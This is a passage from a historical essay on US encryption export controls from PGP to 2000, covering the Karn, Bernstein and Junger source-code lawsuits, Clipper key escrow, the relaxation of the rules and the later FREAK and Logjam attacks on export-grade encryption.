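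Why the government dropped the case remains unknown. Dubois guessed that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau suggest another reason. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book without any challenge from the government, which would have made a prosecution over the electronic version awkward, but their only evidence is the timing. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Keane had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials, so someone in Washington probably weighed the wider consequences, though this does not show which of them mattered.

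The decision to drop the Zimmermann case settled no legal question. Keane told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," as quoted in an anonymous posting, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996). Dubois gave the same warning and said people who broke the law would probably face prosecution.

The investigation frightened people. Three years of lawyers and uncertainty is hard on someone who is never charged, and Dubois's team donated hundreds of hours of work. But it did not reduce the supply of PGP. Zimmermann thought that being "forbidden" and covered in the press had made the program more popular. Back had seen several Americans post encryption programs without getting into trouble, and people were putting a working three-line version of RSA at the bottom of their e-mails.

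### Kerberos and SSLeay

PGP was unusual in leaving the United States with its encryption intact. Other American developers obeyed the rules and removed the encryption from the versions they sent abroad. This worked reasonably well for commercial programs, because foreign customers did not have the source code and could not easily add encryption themselves. Diffie and Landau observe that foreign programmers could add it "immeasurably more easily" if the source code was available.

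Kerberos, MIT's system for letting people prove their identity to computers on a network, relied on DES. MIT prepared an edition for foreign users, called Bones, without the DES routines, which it was not allowed to export, or the calls to them. The American developers had already done most of the work, so Eric Young, an Australian programmer, only had to write his own DES routines from the publicly available standard and put the missing calls back. He named the result eBones, and Swedish programmers later developed their own Kerberos from it.

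In 1995 Young and another Australian, Tim Hudson, began writing SSLeay, a free library for SSL, the method Netscape's browser used to encrypt its connections to websites. Netscape had published a description of SSL, so they could write the library without an American program to start from. SSLeay encrypted at full strength, while the browser that Netscape exported was still limited to 40-bit keys. Programmers could build the library into web servers and other software. When Young and Hudson stopped work on it at the end of 1998, other developers took over the code and renamed it OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world.

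Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told Zimmermann in 2004 that when PGP first appeared, the agency had worried that its source code would show many people how to write strong public-key software, and that the skill would spread. Zimmermann, whom the remark flatters, is our only source for it. Still, it fits the record better than a worry about the program itself would, because PGP 1.0 was weak.

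### Which parts of the licence failed

An export licence for cipher machines gave officials several chances to intervene between the factory and the foreign ministry. With PGP, they lost all of them:

| Part of the licence | Cipher machines | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The manufacturer | Nobody; volunteers in several countries wrote the program |
| Stated customer and use | A foreign ministry, for its own messages | Anyone with a computer and a modem |
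| Conditions of sale | No re-export without permission | A request to pass on as many copies as possible |
| Border check | A customs officer opens the crates | A file travels over a telephone line or network |
| Influence after the sale | Spare parts, repairs and training | New versions come from Amsterdam, New Zealand or Norway |

Even strict enforcement would not have helped much, because a single copy that got through could supply everyone else. By 1995 Back thought it hardly mattered whether another American exported PGP, since thousands of foreign sites already had it.

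Diffie and Landau argue that export policy treated software as a finished, packaged product from a manufacturer whom the government could identify and hold accountable. That was true of most commercial software. RSA Data Security, for example, had customers, contracts and an office, and it complied when officials barred it from selling its best encryption abroad. PGP and SSLeay, however, came from loose groups of programmers in several countries who also used the software. Officials could investigate Zimmermann, but by then others were releasing new versions, and Lankester and Gutmann were outside American jurisdiction.

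The licensing rules assumed that somebody would want to sell the product, and that this person could be made to ask first. Zimmermann gave PGP away, partly because more people would use a free program and partly because selling it would have meant paying for the RSA patent. Giving it away also left him with no sales for the government to block. (Developers of open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone may download, give up control of their copies in the same way.)

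### Few people used it

PGP was available almost everywhere, but most people who wrote e-mail never used it. Zimmermann's manual for version 1.0 was more than thirty pages long. Users first had to make a pair of keys, which took hours for a long key on an old IBM PC. They also had to collect the public keys of everyone they wanted to write to, and remember a pass phrase that nobody could recover for them. To encrypt a letter, they typed a command such as "pgp -e letter.txt Alice_S", and then needed a separate program to send the result. Back noted that companies with lawyers were also wary of the patent and copyright disputes, which private users mostly ignored.

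Nobody seems to have counted PGP's users reliably. The "thousands" in the sources refer to download sites and fan letters. In 1993 Zimmermann was already calling PGP the worldwide standard for encrypted e-mail. That may well have been true, but very little e-mail was encrypted. In 2000 Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "minuscule". They said this was because encryption is hard to build into communication systems and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it.

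People who took the trouble to use PGP often had a strong reason. Amnesty International used it to protect its staff abroad, and some drug dealers used it to hide their accounts. These were perhaps the people whose messages an intelligence agency most wanted to read, but they were also easy to notice. Diffie and Landau point out that when few messages are encrypted, encryption itself marks a message as worth recording. The NSA could still read ordinary traffic as long as the programs most people used had weak encryption or none, and the companies that made those programs still needed export licences.

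## How printed source code passed a control on electronic code

By the mid-1990s, American officials let anyone mail a book of encryption source code abroad without a licence, but required one for the same text on a floppy disk or a website. Opponents of the controls challenged this distinction in court. They also exploited it by printing whole programs as books for volunteers in Europe to scan back into computers.

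### A book and its disk

Phil Karn, a software engineer in San Diego, got the State Department to put the distinction in writing. In February 1994 he asked whether he needed a licence to export the first edition of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code for DES and other ciphers. William Robinson, the director of the department's licensing office, replied that the book was in the public domain and therefore outside the department's jurisdiction. Robinson (1994) added that this ruling did not cover the disks that readers could order from the author. A week later Karn asked about a disk with the same code.

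In May Robinson ruled that the disk was a munition. He wrote that it did not exactly match the book, because each program was in its own file and a user could easily turn it into running software. He called this an "added value" for anyone who wanted to build encryption into a product. Karn appealed twice within the department. The U.S. State Department (1994) mentioned the "strategic level" of the code when it rejected the first appeal. The U.S. State Department (1995) rejected the second. It held that the exemption for published material, which many developers thought protected PGP, covered only information about munitions, and that encryption software was itself a munition "because it can function to encrypt communications".

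Karn sued in September 1995, and that December he tested how much of an obstacle the printed form was. His sworn statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, describes how he scanned the 18 pages that contained triple DES and ran optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns the picture of a page into text. The software mistook the digit 0 for the letter O and the vertical bar for the letter I. Karn corrected the errors he could see, and his compiler, the program that turns source code into running software, flagged others. The cipher still gave wrong answers, and after about an hour he found the last mistake, a number misprinted in one of the book's tables. The whole job took three and a half hours, including about an hour of learning to use the scanner. He estimated that typing in the pages by hand and correcting them would have taken less than five hours.

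### What the 1996 rule exempted

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which kept the distinction between paper and disk. The department's licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which exempted any "printed book or other printed material setting forth encryption source code" but kept "encryption source code in electronic form or media" under control. Much like the State Department, the bureau said the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not because of what people abroad might learn from reading the code.

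Putting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the operator took precautions that included checking that every computer requesting the code was in the United States and making every recipient acknowledge the export rules. The Commerce Department exempted other publicly available software from licensing, but not encryption (Hecker, 2000, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*). For encryption, Clinton also lifted the department's usual duty to consider whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere, so a licence applicant gained nothing by showing that the code was already on foreign websites.

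The official reason does not explain the exemption for books very well. Somebody has to compile source code before it can encrypt anything, whether it comes on disk or on paper, and the disk only saves the work of typing or scanning it. The Bureau seems to have noticed this, because it was still reviewing how to treat "scannable" printed code and reserved the right to control it later.

The government did not explain why it was leaving books alone in the meantime. EFF suggested a reason in *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of its book about the DES-breaking machine: "Judges understand books." EFF argued that officials could persuade a judge that a floppy disk was a dangerous device, but would probably lose the whole system of controls if they tried to punish someone for printing a book. EFF was sponsoring a lawsuit against the controls and was guessing at the government's motives, but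 the guess is plausible because courts have traditionally given printed matter strong protection.

### Three lawsuits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Karn and two other plaintiffs argued that source code was speech and that requiring a license to export it was a prior restraint.

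Karn lost the first round in March 1996. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. But the government was controlling the disk because the code would help foreigners hide their messages, not because it disliked the ideas the code expressed. Richey therefore applied a lenient test, which the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under this test, the control had to serve an important government interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code. Richey replied that whether exporting it still did harm was a foreign policy question for the President.

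Karn's experiment with the scanner did not help him either. He had conceded that the book took more time and effort to use than the disk, and Richey thought this was a rational basis for treating them differently. Richey did not decide whether the government could also control the book, because it had not tried to.

In January 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because the rules had changed, without ruling on the First Amendment. Two years later, in *Karn v. United States Department of State*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called for a hearing on the single question of whether the disk and the book differed materially for someone who wanted to produce a working encryption program. Karn had been arguing about this since 1994, but he never got an answer. In January 2000 the Commerce Department freed most published source code, and he let the court dismiss the case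 as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his own encryption program, had more success in court. In December 1996, a federal judge in California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) that the State Department's licensing was an unlawful prior restraint. After the Commerce Department took over licensing, she struck down its rules as well. She also barred the government from applying them to Bernstein, but this order was on hold during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

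In May 1999 the appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly any limit at all. The process had no firm deadlines, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their messages, and not to express anything. In his view, the freedom to print the code showed that the rules were not aimed at speech. (Karn had used the same freedom to argue that the rules were arbitrary.)

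Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months, because in September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. After the rule change of January 2000, the court returned the case to the original three judges, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. The district court dismissed the case in 2003 because he no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

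The third plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that he would need licences for the programs. He sued instead of applying. A district court ruled against him in 1998, finding that source code was "inherently functional". In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. It also allowed that national security could justify a licence requirement if the government showed that the harm was real.

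In June 2000, only one appeals court ruling that the First Amendment protects source code still stood, although Karn wrote that month that two courts had held this. The court in Bernstein's case had already withdrawn its opinion, and the remaining ruling, in Junger's case, was binding in just four states. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The rulings suggest that the 1996 controls were in some legal danger, especially because officials had so much discretion. But the government changed the rules before a final decision, so we don't know whether the 1996 controls would have survived.

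### Printing PGP

While the courts were considering Karn's 18 pages, other people were printing and scanning much larger programs. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that OCR software could read easily. The foreword included a warning that the book might not be exportable, because the State Department had not ruled on it. International book distributors did not seem to take any notice, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995). Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, reconstructed PGP 2.6.1 by scanning the book. He wrote that it had always been awkward to produce a legal version of PGP outside the United States.

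PGP, Inc., which Zimmermann had set up to sell the program, tried the same thing on a larger scale in 1997. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, the source code of PGP 5 filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages and came out in mid-June, before the program itself. Goldberg (1997) told readers in *PGP 5.0 source available (but not online yet)* they could order the books from a shop in Mountain View, California, where five of the volumes cost $94.

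Activists took the books to Norway for scanning, including Ståle Schumacher, who had already produced an international version of PGP. Green (1997) passed on a call in *New PGP signatures* for proofreaders outside the United States, who would get 100 pages each and would not need a scanner. Antonomasia (1997) reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that by 13 August, about two months after the books appeared, some 80 volunteers had checked the text and the program compiled.

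At Karn's speed, 6,000 pages would have taken one person nearly 1,200 hours. The copy could also contain mistakes that a compiler does not detect, like the wrong number in his table. PGP, Inc. dealt with both problems by printing checksums with the code. A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a piece of text. A very simple one might be the sum of the numbers that computers use to represent the characters. The letter O is 79 and the digit 0 is 48, so confusing the two would change the sum by 31.

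EFF later used PGP's tools to print the designs and software of its DES machine. *Scanning the Source Code* describes the procedure:

1. Before printing, a program calculates a checksum for every line and every page and adds them to the listing. It also replaces tabs and repeated spaces with visible symbols, because a reader cannot tell them apart on paper.
2. A reader scans the pages and runs OCR software on them, after training it to recognise the special symbols.
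3. A checking program recalculates the checksum of each line from the scanned text. If the result differs from the printed number, it opens the text in an editor so that the reader can correct the line.
4. The program uses the page checksum to find errors that the line checksums have missed.

The checking program also had to reach the reader on paper, so EFF included a one-page version that the reader scanned and corrected by hand. Once this version ran, it could check its own scanned text for remaining errors. The reader then used it to check a page containing a better version, which checked the rest of the book. PGP's full set of tools could correct many errors automatically.

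The work soon needed far fewer people. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, was surprised to find that Schumacher and one colleague, Teun Nijssen, had done all of it for the next version, PGP 5.5. Better tools and more practice are the likeliest explanation. (This method would not work for the weights of a large AI model. At a thousand numbers a page, 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages.)

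### What the books achieved

Gene Hoffman, who was head of business development at PGP, Inc., credits the books with ending export controls on cryptography. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020) recalls packing a set into a FedEx box and handing it to Lucky Green at a meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group of encryption activists, and Green sent it off. Commerce Department officials then questioned the company's lawyer, and two weeks later they told him that selling a book was legal.

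Hoffman was recalling events he took part in 23 years earlier, and some of his account is wrong. He says encryption was transferred to the Commerce Department a few months after the inquiry, but the transfer came about six months before the books. His account is also hard to reconcile with Schumacher's 1997 statement that Zimmermann and PGP, Inc. had "no part in this". Schumacher may have meant only the scanning, or he may have wanted to keep the company out of trouble.

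Hoffman also describes the plan as a legal gamble, although the rule of December 1996 already exempted printed code. The plan still carried some risk, because the Bureau had reserved the right to control scannable print, and PGP, Inc. had chosen a typeface for scanners. If Hoffman remembers the outcome of the inquiry correctly, officials decided not to use that power even against code printed for scanning.

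Diffie and Landau make a more modest point about the MIT Press book. They write that the government "made no attempt to challenge the implicit claim" that the First Amendment protects a book even if a computer can easily read it. This seems right, but we can't tell from it whether officials accepted the claim or just didn't want to test it in court.

The books did little to make strong encryption more available abroad, because it was already available there. In 1995 Karn could give the court a list of foreign websites with PGP and much of the code from *Applied Cryptography*. The books added a copy that had left the United States lawfully, which mattered to people who wanted to stay within the law. Some of them were prepared to wait for it. In June 1997 Mark Grant, who wanted to modify PGP 5.0, complained to Green that he couldn't do much until the scanning was finished. The control on electronic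 code delayed programmers like him by perhaps two months.

The books also made the rule hard to take seriously. EFF could sell its DES code on paper to a foreign reader but could not put the same pages on its website. If the reader scanned the book and posted the result abroad, EFF could link to it, because the Commerce Department had said that a page of links to foreign copies was not an export. Richey's argument that the extra effort justified the distinction between printed and electronic code was legally reasonable, but the work took an afternoon for one cipher, and by PGP 5.5 two people could do it for a whole program.

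But printing helped only developers who were willing to make their source code public. PGP, Inc. published its code so that others could look for weaknesses in it. Most software companies kept theirs secret, and they could not use the exemption without giving their code to competitors.

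## What licensing still held back, and why the United States gave it up

Most of the software people used in the 1990s came from companies that kept their source code secret, and these companies still needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. PGP was on servers all over the world, but the browser or word processor on an ordinary office computer usually had weak encryption or none. So whether software ended effective control depends on what the control was meant to achieve.

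The National Research Council gathered from senior officials that export licensing had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, and neither purpose required stopping every copy of the software.

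### The 40-bit agreement

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on a quick way to export weak encryption, according to Diffie and Landau. Mass-market software could move from the munitions list to the milder Commerce list if it met conditions that the State Department published in a newsletter:

- The program encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers whose design RSA Data Security kept secret, and with a 40-bit key.
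- If it used a public-key method to exchange that key, the public key was no longer than 512 bits.
- Neither the user nor another program could change the encryption or lengthen the keys.
- The program passed a test. The State Department sent the company a key and some sample data, and the program had to return the correct encrypted result.

The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind the number 40 and found none. It thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. They write that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in a month or so, which was too weak even for a company's product plans. (A month looks too short. Doligez's 1995 estimate of the computers needed implies well over a year for one PC.)

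But even weak encryption was a nuisance for the NSA if enough people used it. An interception device has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, too little time to search for a key. Diffie and Landau argue that 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier. If they are right, the agency gained more from unencrypted messages than from its ability to break short keys.

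Some customers could get stronger encryption. Software for banking transactions could have keys of any length, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies generally got licences for their own use. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering were exempt from the munitions rules. The 40-bit limit mattered most to companies that wanted to sell the same program to everybody.

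### Why Americans got the weak version too

No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home. But American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, and many of them did not want to maintain two versions of a product. The National Research Council found that writing a second version with a different key length cost relatively little. Manufacturing, marketing and supporting both versions for years cost much more, especially for a program that already came in separate editions for 50 kinds of computer. Diffie and Landau point out that a company with a stronger domestic version was also telling its foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product. Companies would have sold two versions anyway if enough Americans had demanded strong encryption, but few did.

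Netscape made two versions. The one sold in shops could use keys of 128 bits or more, while the one on the internet had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much more convenient that most American users had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

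The State Department and the NSA claimed control even over products that could not encrypt anything, if they had a "socket" where customers could plug in their own encryption. This was meant to stop companies from getting around the rules by exporting a program without encryption and letting the customer add it. One large company sold its main product in parts that customers assembled themselves, and it found no sensible way to export that design with encryption, so its American customers got much weaker protection. Another company removed all its cryptography, including identity checks that it could have exported freely.

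Adding encryption afterwards was also technically hard. Diffie and Landau argue that designers have to build security in from the start, together with the features it protects. PGP, for example, was added afterwards and worked separately from the user's e-mail program.

Companies also couldn't tell in advance what officials would approve. The NSA would discuss a design early on but would not promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet, and the reasons for a refusal could be secret. One American company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts said approval would be quick, but more than a year later the company was still waiting. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

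The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls might well have "slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the United States. Nobody had seriously tried to get Congress to restrict encryption at home, but the controls on foreign sales partly had that effect.

### How effective the control was

In March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Critics of the controls often cited its survey, but a count of products is weak evidence of how many people use them. The National Research Council thought both sides of the dispute were partly right.

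Supporters were right that the controls had slowed the use of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered encryption inside general-purpose products. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption at all. (Neither agency was a neutral party.)

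Critics were right that there were many foreign suppliers and hundreds of thousands of people who probably had the skill to download a program, but corporate buyers wanted products from a reputable company that would support them. Some foreign products were also badly designed. One British manual advised against keys shorter than six characters but allowed keys of a single character, and an Israeli product let users set the minimum length to zero. The Council did not think American security products were better on average, so customers everywhere had trouble telling which ones worked.

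It also could not establish how much of the delay export controls caused. Most Americans did not use encryption even though they could legally use any kind they liked, which suggests that lack of interest would have kept use low for some time even without the controls.

Diffie and Landau conclude that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent widespread encryption, and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". This seems roughly fair as a judgment about widespread use, although the Soviet Union had strong ciphers for almost all of that time. It may even slightly understate the policy's success in the last ten years. By 1991 licensing could no longer keep encryption from anyone determined to have it, but for most of the 1990s it still kept strong encryption out of the programs that most people used by default.

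The NSA seems to have cared more about those programs. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin (*A Milestone in Encryption Control*) that the NSA would happily have accepted a guarantee that no company earning more than $10 million a year would ever write encryption software. The agency assumed that small developers would make mistakes it could exploit.

### The Clipper chip

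Export controls could not stop an American company from selling strong encryption to Americans if the company was willing to give up foreign customers. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded the company to use it. The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993, calling it a "voluntary program" (quoted in ACM, 1994).

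Clipper would have put encryption back into hardware. A single company, Mykotronx, made the chips under a government licence and sealed them so that nobody could read out the design. Equipment makers could export products containing them. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret and had an 80-bit key, much stronger than DES, but the government kept a way to decrypt the calls. This arrangement was called key escrow, and it worked as follows:

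1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two shares and gave them to two different agencies. Both shares were necessary to reconstruct the key.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key, and the chips encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also sent an extra block of data. The block contained the chip's serial number and the key for the call, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid block.
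4. Police who were tapping the line used a key common to all Clipper chips to open the block and read the serial number. They took the number to the two agencies, combined the two shares, and used the permanent key to recover the key for the call.

Key escrow needed a sealed chip, because if Skipjack had been ordinary software, a programmer could have deleted the part that sent the extra block and kept the cipher. Keeping the design secret protected the scheme in the same way, since nobody outside could write a compatible program. Crypto AG's rigged machines had also depended on customers not knowing the design, but those customers did not know that anyone else could read their messages, whereas the US government told Clipper's customers in advance that someone else could read theirs.

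Blaze lists the objections that followed almost immediately. Criminals were unlikely to choose a system the police had said they could decrypt. Outsiders might break into the database of keys. Skipjack was secret, so most cryptographers could not examine it, whereas DES had survived years of public attack. The chip added expense just as ordinary processors were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. Someone who wanted to protect files or e-mail could use PGP for free, check its source code and keep the only copy of the private key. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want Clipper, since American agencies would hold their keys.

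AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. Its telephone device cost more than $1,000, and the government planned to buy 9,000 of them to start the market. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government remained the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

Clipper might have done better if the alternatives had been illegal. A classified 1992 FBI report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin, argued for banning encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. But Congress passed no such law, so Clipper had to compete with cheaper products that let only their users decrypt the data.

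### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

The government then tried to get key escrow into software by offering export permission to companies that adopted it. Under a July 1996 plan, private companies could hold the spare keys instead of federal agencies, and officials started calling the system "key recovery". In October, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Their licences would last six months at a time, so officials could withdraw permission from a company that made no progress.

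Eleven companies, including IBM and Apple, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Some may only have wanted the licences. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined but attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* the following year. He told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and others just didn't want to refuse a government proposal.

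The transfer of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996 was part of the same package. It looked like a big change, but Diffie and Landau note that the officials who handled encryption moved from the State Department along with it. The Justice Department also gained a vote on export policy. The real loosening came over the next four years:

| Date | What companies could export | What the government kept |
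|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, with a promise to develop key recovery; any key length with key recovery built in | Case-by-case licences for most other strong encryption |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without the promise; stronger products for certain industries, mostly in about 45 countries | A technical review of each product |
| January 2000 | Any key length to companies and individuals; retail products to governments too | Technical review, reports on sales, licences for other sales to governments |
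| July 2000 | Any key length to any customer, including governments, in the European Union and eight other countries | Technical review, but no 30-day wait before shipping |

The 1998 and July 2000 dates are when the changes were announced, and the regulations followed a few months later. All these relaxations excluded countries under American embargo, of which there were seven by 1998.

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans, which ended the attempt to trade licences for access to keys. Diffie and Landau call the 1998 change "too little, too late". By then, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys, which cost them no more than shorter ones, and EFF's machine had just broken DES.

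The decisive change came in September 1999, when the government announced the rules that took effect in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to customers outside government. Key length, the main issue since 1992, hardly mattered any more. Officials now asked who the customer was and whether the product counted as "retail", which meant that it was widely sold, needed little support after the sale, and was not meant to protect communications infrastructure. Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise. Individuals and small companies could get strong encryption freely, while the government kept some control over equipment for national communications networks, which were the main targets of American eavesdropping.

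### Why the government gave way

PGP was abroad by 1991, but licensing lasted almost another nine years, so copying alone cannot explain why the United States gave it up. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that PGP had been "background noise" in policy discussions and that commercial products were a much bigger threat to intelligence.

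But the software companies' main argument depended on copying. They told the government that foreign customers would get strong encryption anyway, so the controls would only affect whether those customers bought it from Americans. McConnell recalled that by late 1997 most people in government thought it was too late to stop the spread of encryption and saw little reason to hold American industry back. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said it was better for foreigners to use American products than Israeli, Russian or French ones that the U.S. government knew nothing about.

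Jarvis and Martin conclude that this argument ended key escrow, and that PGP, the lawsuits and Congress mattered much less. Their evidence is thin in places. They interviewed eleven of the 55 people they approached, more than twenty years after the events, and several of the eleven had been lobbyists or executives in the dispute. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed with most of the others and named the court rulings as the main cause. The study also covers the end of key escrow around 1997 but not the rule changes of 1999 and 2000. Even so, officials such as McConnell and Reinsch had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of companies that had defeated their policy.

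It is less clear that the companies were right about their losses. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Baker said nobody had looked closely at the claim that key escrow would ruin foreign sales. In *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over exporting the AI chip of that name, Lewis claims that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. He gives no figures, and in 1996 the National Research Council thought foreign companies had not yet filled the gap.

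The better argument was that lost sales would become visible only when it was too late to win them back, because an organisation that has built its work around one company's software rarely changes it. Online commerce made this more urgent. In 1992 encryption mattered mainly to banks and governments, but by 1999 every shop on the internet needed it. In *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, their report to the President, Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) wrote that the needs of electronic commerce, better foreign products and new ways of distributing software were making the old balance harder to keep.

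The armed forces had their own reason to want a change. Cohen and colleagues reported that 95 percent of the Defense Department's communications used public circuits or commercial hardware and software. The department could no longer afford to have everything custom-made, so it depended on the same products that export controls had been weakening. Diffie and Landau argue that looser controls were the only way to get companies to put strong encryption into those products. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre angrily rejected a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the industry, and said his department had written the first draft of the new strategy. Hamre was defending a decision he had to live with, and his claim that it wasn't a relaxation at all is hard to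 take seriously, but the Pentagon did depend on commercial products.

Congress probably affected the timing. The SAFE bill would have removed most of the government's power to control encryption exports, and Diffie and Landau write that it had passed five committees and was headed for the House floor when the administration gave in. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, three committees approved versions that loosened the controls, while the armed services and intelligence committees approved much more restrictive ones. The President had also threatened a veto. Still, by changing the rules itself, the administration could keep the technical reviews and sales reports, which Hamre said the bill would have abolished.

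The new rules also gave the government a way to end Bernstein's case before it could lose in the Supreme Court. An appeals court had ruled for him in May 1999. McConnell's remark about the lawsuits is not evidence of how officials saw the case that year. He said that briefings for senior officials had never treated the lawsuits as important, but he was talking about key escrow, which the government had dropped before the appeals court ruled.

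Europe had been an obstacle to key escrow since 1997, when the European Commission rejected the idea and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it. The American government then had one success in December 1998, when it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country successor to COCOM, to extend controls to mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, though each member could apply the controls as it liked. A report for the European Parliament in 1999 described Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting commercial communications, and European governments became more interested in strong encryption than in helping the United States restrict it. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close partners. The United States announced similar rules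 within weeks so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage.

Pressure from companies that wanted to sell online seems the most important of these causes. It depended on copying, because the companies could hardly have complained about foreign competition if nobody abroad had been able to write the software. Congress and the courts help explain why the government moved in 1999 and not later, and European policy explains the last step.

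The NSA kept trying to read encrypted messages. Hamre said in 1999 that the intelligence agencies would have to develop new tools, and documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed some of them. Jarvis and Martin describe a programme called BULLRUN, which included getting weaknesses into commercial products without their users' knowledge. According to the *New York Times*, the agency had written a flawed random-number generator and pushed it into an international standard. A software library from RSA, the company that had negotiated the 40-bit agreement, used the generator by default. Secretly weakening products was much more like the Crypto AG operation than like export licensing.

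### What export-grade encryption left behind

The 1992 limits remained in software long after the rules changed. American web servers had to communicate with the export versions of browsers, so SSL included weak "export-grade" settings, with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys. Developers left these settings in place after 2000 because removing them might have broken something and keeping them seemed harmless.

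In March 2015 researchers in France and the United States announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could change the browser's first message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker could then break that key in about seven and a half hours on rented computers, at a cost of about $100. Many servers used the same temporary key for days or weeks, so breaking one key let an attacker read many connections. When the researchers announced the attack, about 37 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA.

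Two months later, an overlapping group announced Logjam, a similar attack on another public-key method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol that succeeded SSL, so it worked even on browsers without bugs. Most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on the large prime number it uses, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. This exposed about 7 percent of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

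Neither announcement included evidence that criminals had used these attacks, and browser makers soon fixed the problem by refusing such short keys. But users in 2015, including Americans, were at risk because of a limit officials had set for foreign customers in 1992.

### The controls that remain

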